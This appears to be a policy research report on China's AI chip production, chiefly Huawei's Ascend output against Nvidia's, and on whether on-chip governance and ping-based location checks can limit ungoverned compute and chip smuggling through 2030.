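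Huawei's revenue also makes it hard to believe that the company sold only 200,000 chips. Tom's Hardware reports that Huawei earned $7.5 billion from AI processors in 2025. That would be $37,500 per chip if it sold 200,000, nearly the $40,000 that Epoch AI gives as the price of Nvidia's far more powerful B300, and about $9,400 per chip if it sold 800,000. A figure of 400,000 is harder to rule out, because the revenue may include other equipment that Huawei sells with the chips.

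Epoch AI and SemiAnalysis agree closely on 2025, but their agreement adds little confidence. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, its Huawei sales figures combine outside analysts' estimates, while its Nvidia figures start from published revenue.

Huawei forecast 2026 revenue of about $12 billion, based on orders from companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. Using Epoch AI's estimate of 1.5 million chips, that comes to $8,000 per chip. This is less than the year before, even though demand had already raised the 950PR's price by about 20 per cent. The 950PR's cheaper memory may explain the fall, or Huawei may have been planning to deliver fewer chips than Epoch AI estimates or expecting more orders.

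Epoch AI's figure for 2026 lies between McGuire's median and high cases. In the high case, Huawei's computing power as a share of Nvidia's falls from about 5 per cent in 2025 to 4 per cent in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. In the median case, it falls from under 3 per cent to 1 per cent. These percentages also depend on Nvidia's growth, and McGuire's assumption of 6.75 million Nvidia chips in 2026 now looks high beside Epoch AI's 5.9 million.

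Patel and colleagues forecast that Chinese HBM would support only 250,000 to 300,000 Ascends in 2026, close to Epoch AI's later estimate of 240,000. They also concluded that Huawei could not make even a million chips without more foreign HBM, because they considered slower memory unsuitable for leading models. They were wrong about this, because Huawei designed a chip around slower memory that now accounts for half its planned units.

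### China's share of the world total

Nvidia is not the only Western designer, and Huawei is not the only Chinese one. Voronoi gives the output of five large designers in the last quarter of 2025:

| Designer | H100e shipped | Share of the five |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 2,960,000 | 65.5% |
| Google | 976,000 | 21.6% |
| AMD | 226,000 | 5.0% |
| Amazon | 221,000 | 4.9% |
| Huawei | 132,000 | 2.9% |

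Google, AMD and Amazon together shipped 48 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia. If they keep that ratio in 2026, Western designers will ship about 34 million H100e, and Huawei's 880,000 will be 2.5 per cent of the combined total. Huawei's share will be smaller if Google's output grows faster than Nvidia's.

The output of other Chinese designers is harder to estimate. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei supplies 80 per cent of the AI computing power China produces. On that assumption, Cambricon, Alibaba, Baidu and the rest would add about 220,000 H100e in 2026, bringing the Chinese total to 1.1 million, or 3.1 per cent of the world total.

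An estimate based on unit counts gives a higher upper limit. Tom's Hardware reports that all Chinese makers together delivered 1.65 million AI chips in 2025, about twice Huawei's output. If the other companies' chips were as powerful as Huawei's, and Huawei still made about half the units, China would make about 1.8 million H100e in 2026, or 5 per cent of the world total. But Epoch AI's figure of 80 per cent for Huawei's share of Chinese-made computing power implies that the other chips are on average only about a quarter as powerful as Huawei's Ascend chips, so China's share of the world total is probably nearer 3 per cent.

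The Decoder reported that Chinese companies hold 41 per cent of China's AI chip market. This is compatible with such a small share of world compute because the figure leaves out every chip sold outside China, and because the Nvidia chips that Chinese buyers obtain are Western-designed wherever they end up.

If every new Western-designed chip carried governance features, those features would cover 95 to 97 per cent of new output in 2026. China's share of the installed stock is also small and may be shrinking. Adding the 2026 estimates to the stock at the end of 2025 gives Huawei about 1.6 million of some 55 million H100 equivalents, or just under 3 per cent, compared with 3 to 4 per cent a year earlier.

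### The memory shortage in late 2026

News from September to December 2026 suggests that memory was still limiting Huawei's chip production. When Huawei presented its plans in September, it admitted that it could not make enough chips to meet demand, according to *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026). That month, Huawei and three other Chinese chip designers raised prices by 20 to 50 per cent as memory became more expensive. *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) reports that Huawei has told some customers to find their own high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and that smugglers have moved it into China through Hong Kong inside decoy processors.

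CXMT, China's largest memory maker, is trying to fill the gap. Popa (2026), in *CXMT to start AI memory production as only 20% to 30%*, relays a Reuters report from late October that the company would begin limited production of HBM3E, an advanced type of HBM, within two months. Only 20 to 30 per cent of its chips worked, against around 70 per cent at the market leader, SK Hynix. One source said that in tests the memory performed more like SK Hynix's previous generation. The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reports that small-scale production has begun. CXMT can afford such low yields for a while because, as Wang (2026) points out in *CXMT cashes in on the DRAM shortage*, a general memory shortage has sharply raised its profits.

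These reports cast some doubt on Epoch AI's figure of 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM. In late November, Downing (2026) found in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* that no Chinese maker was yet producing HBM in volume and that Huawei was shipping its own brand of HBM without saying who made it. CXMT may be making more HBM than outsiders can see, or the memory may be foreign. Leaving out those 240,000 chips would hardly change the overall share, since Huawei's output would still be about 760,000 H100e, or 3.3 per cent of Nvidia's.

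In September, Huawei's rotating chairman, David Wang, said the company had delivered more than 1,000 "supernodes", systems that link many chips, to over 370 customers. Wang did not say how many chips they contained, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). The figure therefore does not show how many AI chips China makes either.

### The Ascend and Nvidia roadmaps

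Both companies have announced stronger chips. The table shows peak speed in petaflops (thousands of trillions of operations a second) for 4-bit arithmetic. Companies use 4-bit arithmetic mainly to run models. The Rubin Ultra figures are Epoch AI's estimates.

| Chip | Due | 4-bit petaflops | Memory bandwidth, terabytes a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | Late 2026 | 2 | 4 |
| Huawei Ascend 960DT | Early 2027 | 4 | 9.6 |
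| Huawei Ascend 970 | Late 2028 | 8 | 14.4 |
| Nvidia B300 | On sale since 2025 | 13.5 | 8 |
| Nvidia Rubin | Late 2026 | 35 | 22 |
| Nvidia Rubin Ultra | 2028 | 38 | 31 |

Epoch AI and McGuire both calculated that Nvidia's best chip in 2027 would be about 17 times as powerful as Huawei's. Huawei has since moved its 960DT chip forward from the fourth quarter of 2027 to the first. If the 960DT arrives on time and is as fast as Huawei originally planned for the 960, Nvidia's best chip will be about nine times as powerful as Huawei's.

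However, releasing the chip early may not increase Huawei's total output. ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026) lists 288 gigabytes of memory for the 960DT. That is three times as much as the smaller version of the 950DT, which Epoch AI expects Huawei to ship in 2026, but the 960DT is only twice as fast. The new chip would therefore provide about a third less computing power per gigabyte of memory, which matters while HBM is scarce.

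Huawei also has few ways to make its chips faster. SMIC cannot buy the extreme-ultraviolet machines that TSMC uses, and it fits about half as many transistors into each square millimetre. Epoch AI expects SMIC's next process to improve density by only 20 per cent, so most of the planned fourfold gain from the 950 to the 970 must come from larger dies or more dies in each package. Both make manufacturing failures more likely. In the longer term, Huawei plans to stack layers of logic vertically, but the first Ascend chip with stacked logic is due in 2030. Nvidia's Feynman chip, made on a much denser process, should have it in 2028.

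### Projections to 2028 and 2030

Epoch AI's baseline for 2028 assumes that Huawei uses only Chinese HBM. It assumes that CXMT starts 5,000 HBM wafers a month at the end of 2025, rising to 30,000 at the end of 2026, 55,000 at the end of 2027 and 100,000 at the end of 2028. Huawei gets 75 per cent of CXMT's HBM in 2026 but 65 per cent in 2028, as other Chinese designers compete for it. Huawei also gets all the HBM from XMC, which makes a tenth as much as CXMT. Finished chips appear five months after the memory wafers enter production. Treating the wafer figures as year-end rates and adding this delay cuts the 2026 estimate by a factor of four, because production is growing so fast that small changes in timing have a large effect.

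On these assumptions, Huawei would make about 1 million H100e in 2028, roughly 1 per cent of Nvidia's output of nearly 100 million. Epoch AI attributes the gap to Nvidia having more usable HBM and to its chips providing more computing power per gigabyte of HBM.

2026: 73 × 2.7 ≈ 200

2028: 11 × 9 ≈ 100

More Chinese memory closes much of the memory gap, but Nvidia's faster chips widen the performance gap. By 2028, Huawei's shortfall in chip performance would be almost as large as its shortfall in memory.

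The baseline probably understates what Huawei will make, because it leaves out smuggled HBM and chips with slower memory. Epoch AI saw no sign in Huawei's plans through 2029 that it would keep using slower memory, but Huawei has since announced a 960PR for the third quarter of 2027, which may use slower memory as the 950PR does. If Huawei made 750,000 slower-memory chips in 2028, each twice as fast as the 950PR, they would add about 760,000 H100e and bring the company's output to just below 2 per cent of Nvidia's.

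Smuggling would have to be on a very large scale to have a larger effect. Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM in 2028 as it got from Chinese makers, its output would rise to about 11 million H100e, still only 11 per cent of Nvidia's. The smuggled HBM would cost more than $40 billion, even at a low price of $15 a gigabyte.

The 2030 projection is much rougher. Epoch AI assumes that China will be starting 2 million memory wafers a month by the end of that year and using 30 per cent of them for HBM, an 18-fold increase in HBM wafers from the end of 2026. The 2 million figure is deliberately optimistic, as some other estimates put the total at 1.4 million. Epoch AI also assumes that Huawei keeps doubling its chips' speed. On these assumptions, Huawei would make the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s in 2030, or 12 to 18 per cent of Nvidia's expected output in 2028.

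China's share of world computing power also depends on chip designers other than Huawei and Nvidia. Epoch AI's assumptions for 2028 leave some memory for other Chinese companies. If they used it as efficiently as Huawei, they would add nearly 50 per cent to Huawei's output. If the output of Google, AMD and Amazon also kept its late-2025 ratio to Nvidia's, China would supply about 1 per cent of new computing power in 2028 in the baseline case. In the optimistic case for 2030, its share would be roughly 10 to 15 per cent if Western output stayed at its 2028 level, and smaller if Western output kept growing.

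### Measuring memory bandwidth instead

H100-equivalents measure peak arithmetic speed, but how fast a chip generates text often depends more on its memory. To produce each word or word fragment, the chip must read the model's weights and a stored record of the conversation from memory, and it may spend much of its time waiting for that data.

Huawei's share is somewhat larger when measured by memory bandwidth. In Epoch AI's baseline, where Huawei uses only Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM), its 2026 output has the memory bandwidth of 300,000 H100s, or 1.4 per cent of Nvidia's total. By 2028 this rises to the equivalent of 2.8 million H100s, or 3.2 per cent of Nvidia's total, compared with 1 per cent when measured by arithmetic performance.

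Including chips with slower or foreign memory greatly raises Huawei's total for 2026. All 1.5 million Ascends together have the memory bandwidth of about 1.1 million H100s, or 5 per cent of Nvidia's total. This estimate takes into account TrendForce's report that a 950PR card on sale has a bandwidth of 1.4 terabytes a second, below the 1.6 that Huawei originally announced.

Performance in use can also differ considerably from either measure. McGuire cites DeepSeek researchers who found that the 910C performed 60 per cent as well as an H100, below its paper rating of 78 per cent. Epoch AI attributes much of Huawei's disadvantage to its software, which is years behind Nvidia's. By contrast, the Chinese developer MiniMax says its M4 model generates 1,589 tokens a second on each 950DT, matching rival models on Nvidia's GB300 (Downing 2026, *MiniMax says its M4 model on Huawei's Ascend 950DT matches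 rivals*). Because the models were different, the result may owe as much to M4's design as to the chip. M4 also moves part of its stored context from HBM to ordinary solid-state drives, so good software can reduce the need for scarce HBM.

### What would overturn the projections

China's AI chip output could rise fastest if the United States relaxed its controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM), as Beijing has asked. Legal sales could supply far more HBM than smugglers can. Patel and colleagues calculated that with enough memory for all its advanced logic dies, Huawei could have made more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026. That would be about 3.9 million H100 equivalents, or 17 per cent of Epoch AI's figure for Nvidia. With enough memory, logic or packaging would eventually limit output. Epoch AI assumes that neither will be the limit before 2028, and if either were, its estimates for Chinese HBM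 would be too high.

CXMT could also improve faster than expected. Raising its yield from 25 to 70 per cent would nearly triple the HBM it gets from each wafer, though Epoch AI's projection already includes some improvement. China might start making its own extreme-ultraviolet machines, which would ease the limit on chip performance, but Epoch AI does not expect this until after 2030.

China's share would also rise if Western output fell short. Nvidia is considering giving Rubin Ultra less memory because of the global shortage. Epoch AI's estimate of that chip's speed could also be too low by almost half, or slightly too high. A long interruption to TSMC's production in Taiwan is a much larger risk, and would increase China's share of new output even if Huawei made no extra chips.

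## What a small ungoverned share of compute can do

Three or four per cent of the world's AI compute is still a lot of chips. Huawei is expected to produce the equivalent of 880,000 H100s in 2026, which is more than a developer needs for one very large training run.

### The chips needed for a frontier training run

The number of chips depends on the size of the run, the time available, the speed of each chip and its utilisation, meaning the share of that speed that goes into the model's own calculations:

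chips = operations ÷ (operations per second per chip × utilisation × seconds)

Suppose a developer wants to perform 10<sup>27</sup> operations in 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. An H100 performs about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, and 40 per cent is a reasonable utilisation:

10<sup>27</sup> ÷ (10<sup>15</sup> × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10<sup>6</sup>) ≈ 290,000 H100e

That is a third of Huawei's output for the year. A developer that trains in 8-bit arithmetic, as DeepSeek does, might need only half as many chips, because the H100 runs twice as fast in that format.

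A frontier run in 2026 may be larger than this. According to Epoch AI, the largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and the compute behind frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Grok 4 came out in July 2025, so extrapolating from that trend gives about 2.5 × 10<sup>27</sup> operations for the largest runs of mid-2026, though developers rarely publish the figure. At 40 per cent utilisation, such a run would need 720,000 H100e, or four-fifths of Huawei's output.

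Ascend chips usually fall short of that utilisation. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026) assumes 30 per cent, which Huawei reported for a run on about 6,000 Ascends. It also estimates that failures, restarts and communication delays leave only 40 to 75 per cent of the time productive. If 60 per cent of the time is productive, overall utilisation is 18 per cent. The middle column below uses 34 per cent, the best result one Chinese team has reported for the 910C.

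| Operations in the run | H100e at 40% | H100e at 34% | H100e at 18% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> (Grok 4) | 145,000 | 170,000 | 320,000 |
| 10<sup>27</sup> | 290,000 | 340,000 | 640,000 |
| 2.5 × 10<sup>27</sup> (2026 trend) | 720,000 | 850,000 | 1.6 million |

With Ascends at 18 per cent, a training run on the 2026 trend would take nearly twice Huawei's annual output of 880,000 H100e, but a run the size of Grok 4's would take little more than a third. The 950PR accounts for 380,000 H100e of that output, and its slower memory makes it poorly suited to training. That leaves about 500,000 H100e.

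The chips also have to be in one place, or at least closely linked. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated from satellite images of cooling equipment that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia had about 81,000 H100e in operation, with a range of 36,000 to 141,000. They found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed it. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee has about 14 times Horinger's capacity.

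At 34 per cent utilisation, Horinger would take 14 months to perform 10<sup>27</sup> operations and almost three years to complete a run on the 2026 trend. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the site will reach 141,000 H100e in early 2028. China therefore makes enough chips for a frontier run but has not gathered enough of them at one site. It could combine several sites, though chips from different Chinese designers would be hard to use together. Cunningham notes that their software, communication systems and number formats differ, and found little public evidence of anyone training a single model on several makes of chip.

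### What developers have trained on Ascend chips

In 2025 DeepSeek tried and failed to train R2, the planned successor to its R1 reasoning model, on Huawei's Ascend chips. It released a preview of its next major model, V4, in April 2026, but the evidence about how it trained V4 is incomplete. The Daily Star's *DeepSeek previews new V4 model, runs on Huawei chips* relays a Reuters report that DeepSeek used Huawei's chips for part of the training of V4-Flash, the smaller version. DeepSeek did not say whether it also used Nvidia's chips, and Huawei did not specify the stage of training. The stage matters because pre-training, when a model learns from trillions of words, takes far more computation than the fine-tuning that follows. *Meituan debuts China’s biggest AI model trained on local chips* (Shen, 2026) reports that DeepSeek used Chinese chips only for inference (running the finished model)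 with the larger V4-Pro.

The evidence is better for post-training, the work that turns a pre-trained model into a useful one. In *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), a team at the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute describes post-training the published V4-Pro on 910Cs. With the standard open-source recipe, the chips reached only 11.67 per cent utilisation. Profiling showed that communication between chips took up half the processing time, and that their arithmetic units sat largely idle during one of V4's more irregular operations. The team raised utilisation to 34.22 per cent by rearranging the work and rewriting the low-level code. The cluster had at least 1,000 chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*, so the result may not carry over to a cluster a hundred times as large.

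Meituan, a food-delivery company, has gone furthest. In June 2026 it published LongCat-2.0, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, which it says it trained entirely on Chinese chips. Meituan's *LongCat-2.0* reports that pre-training covered more than 35 trillion tokens (words or word fragments) and finished without reverting to an earlier saved version. Meituan did not name the chips, but it used Huawei's communication software. Cunningham infers from the chips' small memory that they were Ascend 910Bs or similar.

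Meituan's figures allow a rough check of how fast the chips worked. 杨 (2026), in *训练全程由国产芯片完成，美团万亿级参数大模型 LongCat-2.0 发布*, reports a cluster of 50,000 chips and a steady pace of more than a trillion tokens a day. Training takes about six operations per token for each active parameter, and LongCat uses about 48 billion of its parameters at a time:

6 × 48 billion × 1 trillion ≈ 2.9 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations a day

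That works out to 67 trillion operations a second for each of the 50,000 chips. The H100s in the earlier calculation perform 400 trillion, so each does the work of about six of Meituan's chips. At the speed of Meituan's chips, a run of 10<sup>27</sup> operations in 100 days would take 1.7 million chips, almost three times the 600,000 Ascend 910Bs that Huawei had sold by March 2026, though fewer 910Cs or 950s would be needed.

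LongCat needed about 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a fiftieth of Grok 4's total. In Meituan's own comparison, it scored 59.5 on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Pro, above GPT-5.5's 58.6 but below Claude Opus 4.8's 69.2. According to Cunningham, independent benchmarks rank it lower, near small American models such as Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite.

Ascend chips can pre-train a large, competent model, but nobody has shown that they can train a leading one. Chinese developers have had little reason to try while they can get better chips. Epoch AI expects them to keep preferring Western chips for training for at least the next few years, and to accept the extra cost of Chinese chips when Western ones are hard to obtain.

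### Serving users, running agents and doing experiments

Ascends compare better with Nvidia's chips at running models than at training them, because running a model often depends more on memory than on arithmetic. Cunningham estimates that one Nvidia GB300 does the work of eight to ten Ascends when training models but only three to five when running them.

A small share of world compute is enough to serve hundreds of millions of users with an efficient model. According to a leaked transcript, DeepSeek's founder told investors that the company had been allocated about 16,000 Huawei chips. Cunningham calculates that this many chips could process 3.1 to 4.8 trillion tokens a day with V4-Pro, or several times more with V4-Flash. Demand from DeepSeek's business customers is between 3 and 10 trillion tokens a day. If all 1.5 million Ascends made in 2026 performed as well as DeepSeek's, which is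 optimistic because the 950PR has slower memory, they could process at least 290 trillion tokens a day. That would give half a billion people almost 600,000 tokens each per day, far more than ordinary chat requires.

Agents would use up this compute much faster. An agent that takes 300 steps on a task and reads 100,000 tokens at each step processes 30 million tokens. The same chips could run about 10 million such tasks a day, or more if they stored and reused earlier work. That would support very large teams of agents for one government or company, but not an agent working all day for every office worker in China.

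The compute needed for research is a tighter limit. Cunningham estimates that the final training run may account for a fifth or less of the compute in a development programme, with the rest going to trial models, tests of data and post-training. At one fifth, a final run of 10<sup>27</sup> operations implies a programme of 5 × 10<sup>27</sup>. With Ascends at 18 per cent utilisation, this programme would occupy 880,000 H100e for a full year. That is all of Huawei's 2026 output, so none would be left for serving users or running agents.

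American developers can do all of these things at once. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI alone was using 10 to 15 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, or 2 to 3 million H100e. The Ascend chips Huawei will have shipped by the end of 2026 total about 1.6 million H100e. Broadcom shipped 2 million H100e of Google's TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. That is more than twice what Huawei is likely to make all year.

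### How far Chinese models trail

DeepSeek estimated in its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), that its model was about three to six months behind the leading American models in reasoning. By October 2026 the gap looked small. 박 (2026), in *중국 AI, 미국 턱밑 추격…문샷AI·딥시크 'AA 평가' 최상위권*, reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, ranked fourth on the testing firm Artificial Analysis's general index, three points behind the best American model. DeepSeek came second in a test of cybersecurity skills. The state-owned newspaper China Daily reported in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) that the performance gap was around 3 per cent, the lowest on record.

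American developers have since released stronger models. In November, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra topped Epoch AI's capabilities index. Late that month, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that China's lag could grow to as much as nine months.

These comparisons measure Chinese companies more than Chinese chips. The leading Chinese models still depend on American chips for training, as the South China Morning Post reported when V4 came out. LongCat better shows what Ascends can do, and it trails by more. Losing all access to Western chips would probably widen the gap, but it is hard to say by how much, because LongCat also differs from its rivals in design, data and developer.

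### How results spread beyond the chips

Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given result. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* cites an Epoch AI estimate that algorithms improve about threefold a year. If that continued, a model that needed 290,000 H100e for 100 days in 2026 would need about 97,000 in 2027 and 32,000 in 2028. Horinger could then train it without new chips, even at Ascends' lower utilisation.

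Many of these improvements cross borders. CSIS notes that American researchers have reproduced results from DeepSeek's papers, and that American companies had already discovered some of the methods without publishing them. Chinese developers can also learn from published American work. They can use distillation, training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, although Ahmed lists a crackdown on the practice among the pressures on Chinese labs.

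Open-weight release goes further, because once a developer publishes a model's parameters, anyone with enough hardware can run or modify it. Meituan published LongCat under a licence with few restrictions, along with instructions for running it on Nvidia-type GPUs and Chinese processors. No chip feature can recall a model after others have copied it, even if it was trained on governed chips and then published or stolen. Aarne and Petrie note that an attacker might need to compromise only one governed chip to extract a powerful model from the system.

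Modifying a published model can also make it much more capable. DeepSeek's July update of V4-Flash had the same size and design as the April preview, but with extra post-training. DeepSeek says the update substantially outperformed the preview of the much larger V4-Pro on several agent and coding benchmarks.

### Governing the moving frontier

Despite this spread, Aarne and Petrie think governing the most advanced models of the day is probably enough, because the developers with the most compute will stay ahead and can use their head start to prepare defences. CSIS quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that companies put the savings from efficiency gains into training smarter models.

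The production figures support this argument, as long as the fivefold annual growth continues. By mid-2028 a frontier run would take about 6 × 10<sup>28</sup> operations, or 18 million H100e running for 100 days. Epoch AI projects that Huawei would make about 1 million H100e that year using Chinese memory. Huawei's whole output in 2026 could just about train a frontier model at good utilisation, but its 2028 output would fall far short. The leaders would also have many more chips for running defensive models.

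The length of the leaders' head start is less reassuring, because the best Chinese models seem to trail by only months. Cunningham estimates that Moonshot's Kimi K3 took about 2.4 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations to pre-train, roughly a twentieth of Grok 4's total. If algorithms improve threefold each year, those improvements alone would take almost three years to make up the difference. The estimate for K3 is uncertain, because Moonshot has not said how much data it used and Cunningham borrowed LongCat's figure. Even so, a developer with much less compute can evidently follow closely, helped by published methods, careful design and possibly distillation. A regime that governs the frontier would therefore probably give months of warning, and perhaps longer against a developer with only Ascends.

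Some defences may take only months to put in place. A company whose model finds flaws in common software can report them and get most of them fixed in that time, though many users install fixes late. Developing and distributing a vaccine against a new pathogen usually takes longer. The amount of compute on each side matters most when the attacker also needs a lot of it, as in a hacking campaign that runs thousands of agents at once, and much less when the attacker only needs a model to answer a few questions correctly.

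The argument also depends on ungoverned developers staying behind. China could try to catch up by directing most of its Ascend chips to a single project. Cottier and Bye's work suggests that other countries would have some warning, because a site large enough to hold those chips would need cooling equipment visible in satellite images. Several smaller sites would be easier to miss.

### How large a gap each purpose can tolerate

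Keeping Western chips from China is the goal that remains achievable with the largest ungoverned share of compute. Shilov (2026), in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, reports that Huawei cannot meet demand in China, and McGuire, in an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, expects the shortage to worsen. While the shortage lasts, a smuggled Western chip adds to China's computing power, whatever share of world compute Huawei supplies.

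Rules for American developers can also work despite a large gap in chip coverage. A company that needs 2 or 3 million H100e could not move its work to Ascends, even if doing so were legal and Huawei sold the company its entire output. Moving a single training run would be easier, since a few hundred thousand H100e would be enough, but Chinese buyers are already competing for those chips. Ungoverned supply would have to grow several times over and become available outside China before these companies could realistically use it to avoid the rules.

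Preventing misuse by small groups would require governing nearly all compute. Cunningham considers one of Huawei's 384-chip systems about the right size for serving a model as large as V4. Such a system provides 300 H100e, or 0.03% of Huawei's 2026 output, and smaller models need far less. A thousand chips were enough to post-train V4-Pro. On-chip rules for new Western hardware cannot prevent a small group from running a published model on older Western chips, let alone on Chinese ones.

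How much ungoverned compute the members of an international agreement could tolerate depends on where they set the limit on training runs. If they banned runs above 10<sup>27</sup> operations, a violator would need about 80,000 H100e at 40 per cent utilisation to finish one in a year, or 180,000 H100e of Ascends at 18 per cent. That is between 0.2 and 0.5 per cent of the world's output in 2026, and Horinger alone already has the lower amount. If the limit were the 10<sup>25</sup> operations in the EU's AI Act, 800 H100e would be enough. Members could tolerate more ungoverned chips each year if the limit rose with the frontier, whereas a limit meant to prevent a particular capability would have to fall about threefold a year as algorithms improved. In either case, China already has far more ungoverned compute than the agreement could leave uninspected.

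## What location checks on Western chips achieve as Chinese supply grows

Location checks are meant to keep Western chips out of China, so their value depends on how much computing power they would keep out and how much China would still have. Chinese developers get compute from smuggled chips, but they also buy domestic chips, import Nvidia's H200 under licence and rent Western chips in data centres abroad. Location checks do little about these other sources.

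### How a ping check limits a chip's distance

Ping-based location verification uses a trusted server at a known location. The server sends the chip a random number and times how long the chip takes to sign it with its secret key and return it. The server then checks the signature with the matching public key to confirm that the right chip replied.

Light covers about 200 km of optical fibre in a millisecond. Because the signal has to go out and come back, each millisecond allows at most 100 km:

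maximum distance = 100 km × round-trip time in milliseconds

Suppose an exporter sold a chip to a data centre in Johor, in southern Malaysia, and the server is in Singapore. Over optical fibre, a reply after 4 milliseconds puts the chip within 400 km of Singapore, while a reply from Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away, would take at least 26 milliseconds. A relay in Johor would not help a smuggler, because the random number would still have to travel to Shenzhen for the chip to sign it. A radio link could shorten the delay, since radio waves travel at about 300 km per millisecond. A cautious verifier would therefore allow 150 km of distance for each millisecond of the round trip, and a reply from Shenzhen would still take at least 17 milliseconds.

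Cables bend, routers delay traffic and the chip takes time to sign, so the distance limit is usually much larger than the true distance. Timing the replies to several servers narrows the area, because the chip must be within range of all of them. IAPS found the method much less precise than GPS but harder to fake, and precise enough for enforcing export controls.

A late reply does not show that a chip has moved, because a congested network could also cause the delay. If the Johor chip took 40 milliseconds to reply, it could be up to 4,000 km away, a range that includes both Johor and Shenzhen. The delay looks more suspicious if the chip used to reply in 4 milliseconds and now always takes 40.

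A missing reply is even harder to interpret, because the owner may have switched the chip off, put it in storage, connected it to a private network or sold it to a smuggler. It is mainly a reason to send an inspector, and a stronger one when a thousand chips from the same buyer stop replying in the same week. To notice that pattern, officials need to know who is supposed to have each chip, which is why IAPS recommends a central registry.

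The most serious attack is to copy a chip's secret key. A computer in Johor with the copied key could answer on time for a chip in Shenzhen. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that someone with physical access to a chip might be able to extract its key. They propose identifying each GPU by measurable differences in its hardware instead, and their prototype recognised up to 100 per cent of GPUs in small tests. The method would need to do nearly as well on hundreds of thousands of chips, since even a 1 per cent error rate would produce thousands of false alarms.

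### CSET's comparison of five methods

In October 2026 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, published a study of location verification by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen. Feldgoise explained the results in an interview, Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026). The study compares five kinds of method:

- physical inspections
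- inspections by mail
- inspections by video
- inventory management tools
- geolocation, which includes GPS, ping checks and estimates based on the networks a chip connects to

CSET asked whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and ping checks met all four criteria. The other methods all fell short on security, and some also failed on accuracy or verifiability. CSET recommends that BIS at first let companies use any method that meets the four criteria.

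They then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to estimate what the two surviving methods would cost and how many diverted chips they would detect. Physical inspections never detected more chips per dollar than ping checks. That makes the ranking fairly secure, provided the scenarios covered the conditions smugglers and inspectors face. Inspections are still useful for following up a suspicious result, and CSET concludes that the best system would probably combine ping checks with a small number of inspections.

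It is much less certain how much smuggling such a system would prevent. Feldgoise told Tavenner that ping checks have "serious limitations". He expects them to give investigators leads and force smugglers to spend money on evasion, but says nobody can know exactly how much smuggling the extra cost would deter. He also regards complete prevention as impossible under any system, so the realistic aim is to find and break up large smuggling rings.

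The share of diverted chips that a check detects differs from the share it stops. Suppose a smuggling ring ships the same number of chips every month for a year, and officials detect the first shipment. If they cut off the supplier within three months, they stop three-quarters of the year's chips. If the investigation takes nine months, they stop a quarter. BIS's staff shortage could therefore let many chips through even after a good check detects the diversion.

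### How many chips smugglers move

Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. That was enough for one or two of the largest AI supercomputers of early 2026.

Estimates of this kind start from the cases that prosecutors and journalists have uncovered. There are more than ten known schemes, and together they set a minimum. Researchers at Epoch AI and CNAS have built statistical models to estimate the rest. The result depends heavily on how much smuggling goes undetected:

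total = known smuggling ÷ (1 − undetected share)

Feldgoise gives 50 and 90 per cent as examples of possible undetected shares. If the known schemes moved 100,000 chips, the total would be 200,000 at 50 per cent and 1 million at 90 per cent. The figure of 450,000 could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

Individual cases can be very large. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites a New York Times report that a market vendor in Shenzhen arranged a shipment worth over $100 million. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), a report for the investigative non-profit C4ADS, uses Chinese government records, trade data and company records to trace three likely routes into China: universities that acquire restricted chips, traders that send them on through South-East Asia, and an importer, already under American scrutiny, with $4.6 billion of chips. At about $40,000 a chip,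 $4.6 billion would buy 115,000 chips, though some of the money would have paid for other server parts and some of the chips may not have gone to China. Even so, one company of that size can change a national estimate considerably.

Ping checks would help most with chips that traders send on from South-East Asia. These chips may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before they reach a user, and BIS currently relies on trade data, tips, intelligence and a limited number of visits to trace them.

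### Licensed H200s and rented chips

The United States lets Nvidia sell some H200s to China, case by case. The H200 counts as 1 H100e because it has the same peak arithmetic speed as the H100, though it has more memory. Tang and Tran (2026) concluded in *A Changing Export Control Landscape* that these sales help Chinese companies train frontier models in the short term. They saw no sign that the sales were weakening China's effort to replace American chips with its own.

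China has been slower to allow imports of H200 chips than the United States has been to allow their export. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, waiting to enter the mainland. The Chinese government had let some in but had not approved large-scale imports. Several big internet companies had each obtained about 10,000.

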